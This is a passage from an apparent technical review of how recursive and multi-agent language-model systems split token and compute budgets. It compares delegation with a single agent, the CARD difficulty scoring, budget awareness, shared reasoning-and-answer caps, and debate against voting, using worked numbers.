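| Test | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting, medium | 775 | 181 |
| Crafting, hard | 8,619 | 1,225 |
| Long transcripts | 15 | 325 |
| Web research | 20 | 561 |

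Dividing the work among agents saves tokens because each agent rereads less history. At each step, an agent reads everything it has done so far, so the total it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 100 tokens, one agent taking 250 steps reads about 3.1 million tokens, while ten agents taking 25 steps each read a combined 325,000.

Computers can store text they have processed and reuse it, which costs much less than processing it again. On the hard crafting problems, the researchers estimate that perfect reuse would cover 8,593,000 of the single agent's 8,619,000 tokens and 965,000 of the recursive agent's 1,225,000. That leaves 26,000 new tokens for the single agent and 260,000 for the recursive one. If all new tokens cost the same, delegation therefore saves money only when a reused token costs more than about 3% as much as a new one.

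On the other two tests, the single agent used few tokens because it did less. In training it couldn't fit a whole transcript into its context and learned to search for matching words instead of reading. This was quick but inaccurate, with an average score of 0.20 against 0.32. In web research, the recursive agent answered 20 of 50 questions and the single agent answered 12. On the questions both answered, delegation used 28 times as many tokens for the same result. It would have been better to send those questions to the single agent, but that requires knowing in advance which ones it can answer.

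The gains don't seem to come only from using more compute. On hard crafting problems, the recursive agent succeeded 88% of the time. The single agent solved 48% of them within 25 attempts each, even though those attempts took about twice as many steps. This is good evidence that delegating can be better than retrying, but it doesn't show whether the recursive agent divided its steps well among the subtasks.

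Under the crafting instructions, the parent is supposed to give each subtask a number of steps, much like Ought's grant. The suggested number is eight to ten per level of the recipe, so an item four levels deep would get 32 to 40. It is unclear whether this number had any effect, because it is missing from the paper's list of available actions, and every agent in the experiment is described as having 25 steps. The number also looks more like a limit on one worker than a budget for a branch. Hard problems have recipes seven to nine levels deep, so they would get at most 90 steps, but the trees that solved them used 694 on average.

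### Predicting difficulty before starting

Another approach is to estimate how hard each part is and set its budget accordingly. Qasim, Zhang and Rehman (2026), in *Complexity Agnostic Recursive Decomposition of Thoughts*, trained a small model on 100,000 labelled problems to predict 30 features of a question, such as how many steps it needs and how likely it is to mislead. Their system, CARD, combines four of these into a difficulty score from 0 to 10:

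ρ = 0.30 × steps + 0.25 × trap level + 0.25 × difficulty + 0.20 × chance of failure.

If a question's score ρ is below 3, the solver answers it directly. Otherwise it splits the question into the predicted number of steps and scores each step the same way. A step scoring below 3 gets one attempt, a step from 3 up to 6 gets 1.5ρ attempts, rounded up, and a harder step gets ten. Three steps with scores of 2, 4 and 7 would get 1, 6 and 10 attempts.

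Although the paper's title calls CARD recursive, the published procedure splits a question only once. It has no total budget, so a question with many hard steps uses more compute. It sets each step's budget independently, as would happen if workers responded to a fixed price. But it bases that budget on the step's difficulty, not on how much another attempt would help, so a hopeless step still gets ten attempts.

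Using a 1.7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, CARD reached 89.2% accuracy with 921 tokens per problem. A method that splits every problem the same way reached 87.9% with 1,987 tokens, and the model without splitting reached 87.5% with 1,798. CARD saved the most tokens on easy problems. It used 367 tokens per problem on the easiest quarter and 1,897 on the hardest, while the fixed method used about 2,000 on each.

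The hardest quarter of the problems comes closest to comparing the methods at equal budgets. CARD solved 71.2% of those problems and the fixed method solved 68.3%. If Qasim and colleagues used the full test of 1,319 problems, the difference is about ten problems and could be due to chance. The overall figures they report also don't match the averages of the four quarters. For CARD, they report 89.2% and 921 tokens, but the quarters average 86.7% and 1,016 tokens. For the fixed method, they report 87.9%, but the quarters average 82.1%. The size of the overall gain is therefore uncertain.

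Qasim and colleagues also asked the model to estimate difficulty. Accuracy fell to 77.4%, and to 76.1% when the model reasoned about the difficulty first, both about ten points worse than without splitting the problems. A parent that sets grants by its own impression of each subquestion might reduce accuracy similarly. A trained estimator may help if the tree handles many questions of a familiar kind, though Qasim and colleagues expect each new subject to need its own features and labels.

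### Showing the model what it has left

A model can't adjust to a budget that it doesn't know about. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* found that an agent barely used a larger search allowance. It also describes the opposite problem, in which an agent with no information about its budget used up its searches on a brute-force approach to one question and failed. With a running record of what it had left, the agent chose different strategies for large and small budgets. The paper's own system, BATS, also takes the remaining budget into account when deciding whether to check an answer. The individual runs are illustrations that the researchers selected, so they don't show how often either problem occurs, but the paper reports consistent gains across models and tests.

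Ought's idea of hiding the remaining budget from workers could let the system reuse more answers, but workers might then choose worse strategies than they would if they could see the budget.

*Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2025) studies which agent should do each subtask, rather than how much work to put into it. Each agent has a cost and a quality for each subtask, and each agent gets exactly one subtask. The Hungarian algorithm solves this problem exactly, and the paper compares language models' choices with its solution.

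Giving a worker the question it can answer in the fewest calls can increase the total number of calls. Suppose worker A would use 1 call on question X and 2 on question Y, while worker B would use 2 on X and 9 on Y. Giving X to A leaves Y for B, for a total of 10 calls, whereas giving Y to A and X to B takes only 4. In HCH the workers are all copies of one person, so it makes no difference who gets which question. The assignment would matter in a tree that mixes large and small models, as Zhang and colleagues' system does when GPT-5 calls the smaller GPT-5-mini.

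### Reasoning and answering under one cap

*The Coupling Tax* also measures how much accuracy a model can lose when its reasoning and its answer share one token limit. With a limit of 512 tokens per school mathematics problem, Qwen3-8B got 93.1% right when it answered without a separate reasoning stage and 56.9% when it reasoned first.

Most of the loss came from reasoning that hit the limit. The model finished in time on 37.4% of problems and got 99.0% of those right. On the rest it got 31.8%, which gives

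0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%.

One remedy is to reserve a separate budget for the answer. If the reasoning runs out of tokens, a second call reads the unfinished reasoning and writes an answer. On harder problems, this raised accuracy by 12.2 points when reasoning was limited to 2,048 tokens and by 2.2 points when it was limited to 4,096. The benefit was smaller at the higher limit because fewer runs were cut off, 55% instead of 91%.

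A parent could also check whether a worker reached its limit, which may be easier to interpret than how much the worker used. In this experiment, finishing within the limit was an excellent sign of success, probably partly because the model finishes easy problems sooner. A parent with spare budget could therefore prioritize workers that ran out. Finishing within the limit might be a less reliable sign for agents that tend to stop after partial progress, as many did in R^3-Bench.

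### Reading other workers' answers

Reading uses up the same space. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, work out how many copies of a model should debate a question when each copy has a fixed window of W tokens. The question takes q tokens, overhead takes c, and each message from another copy takes m. With n copies, each has

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left for reasoning. The chance that a copy answers correctly rises with g along an S-shaped curve,

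p × g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ),

where p is its accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is the room at which it reaches half of that, and κ sets how steeply the curve rises.

More copies also make the vote more reliable, but less so if they tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ now stands for the correlation between their errors, n copies are worth n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. The best group size maximises

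(lead of the right answer) × √(number of independent copies),

where the lead is the chance of the right answer minus the chance of the most common wrong one.

In an invented example, W is 2,000, the question and overhead take 300 tokens, and each message takes 200. The other values are p = 0.9, g₀ = 500, κ = 4 and ρ = 0.3, and 30% of wrong answers are the same answer.

| Copies | Tokens left for reasoning | Chance of being right | Independent copies | Score |
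|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 0.88 | 1.9 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1,100 | 0.86 | 2.1 | 1.19 |
| 6 | 700 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 300 | 0.10 | 2.6 | −0.27 |

Four copies are best. With eight, each copy has so little room to reason that the vote favours a wrong answer.

In the experiments, reading the other copies' answers rarely helped. Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with simple voting, in which the copies never see each other's work, across 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size. Voting did at least as well in 93% of them, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. Voting's average advantage fell from 42 points with a window of 1,200 tokens to less than one point by 6,000.

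Debaters can avoid reading each other's answers because they all answer the same question, but a parent in a question tree has to read its subanswers because they contain information the parent lacks. Reading uses just as many tokens in either case. A parent with a 2,000-token window that reads eight 200-token answers has at most 400 tokens left for the question and for combining the answers. Giving each subquestion a larger compute budget doesn't free up any of the parent's window, and it leaves less room if the answers get longer.

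### How far are these systems from the best split?

Nguyen and colleagues compare their predictions with an oracle that picks the group size with the highest measured accuracy for each model and task. Their method fell short of the oracle by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 4.1 points for always using one copy and 26.8 for always using the largest possible group. Part of the 1.4-point gap may be luck, because picking the highest measured score also benefits from random variation.

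The method did well with little testing because it measured single copies at several token limits instead of running whole debates. With the same number of tokens, it could test on 26 to 79 questions, while methods that ran debates could test on only one or two. A designer of question trees might similarly measure how workers perform with different budgets before building a large tree.

However, this oracle sets how many copies work on one question, not how to divide a budget among different subquestions. The best evidence on dividing a budget still comes from problems without nesting. The R^3-Bench results suggest that a model's own split can beat an equal one when budgets are very tight, and Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's experiments suggest that a simple calculation can beat the model.

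None of these experiments tests whether workers in a tree divide a fixed budget better than an equal split would. Zhang and colleagues vary the depth but don't limit how much compute each run uses. *Recursive Agent Optimization* compares a recursive agent with a single agent. CARD compares two methods that use different amounts of compute on most problems. A direct test would fix the total for the whole tree, let every worker decide how much to grant each of its subcalls, and then run the same trees again with equal grants.

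Finding the best split in hindsight would take the most compute. There are 455 ways to divide 12 calls among four subquestions, so running each one ten times takes 4,550 trials for a single parent question. If the branches are independent, researchers can instead measure each subquestion at every budget from 0 to 12, which is 52 combinations, or 520 trials. The best split would then need fresh trials, because the top result among so many noisy ones will usually look better than it is. Crafting problems would suit this test because a program can check whether each subtask succeeded and researchers can choose how deep the recipes go.
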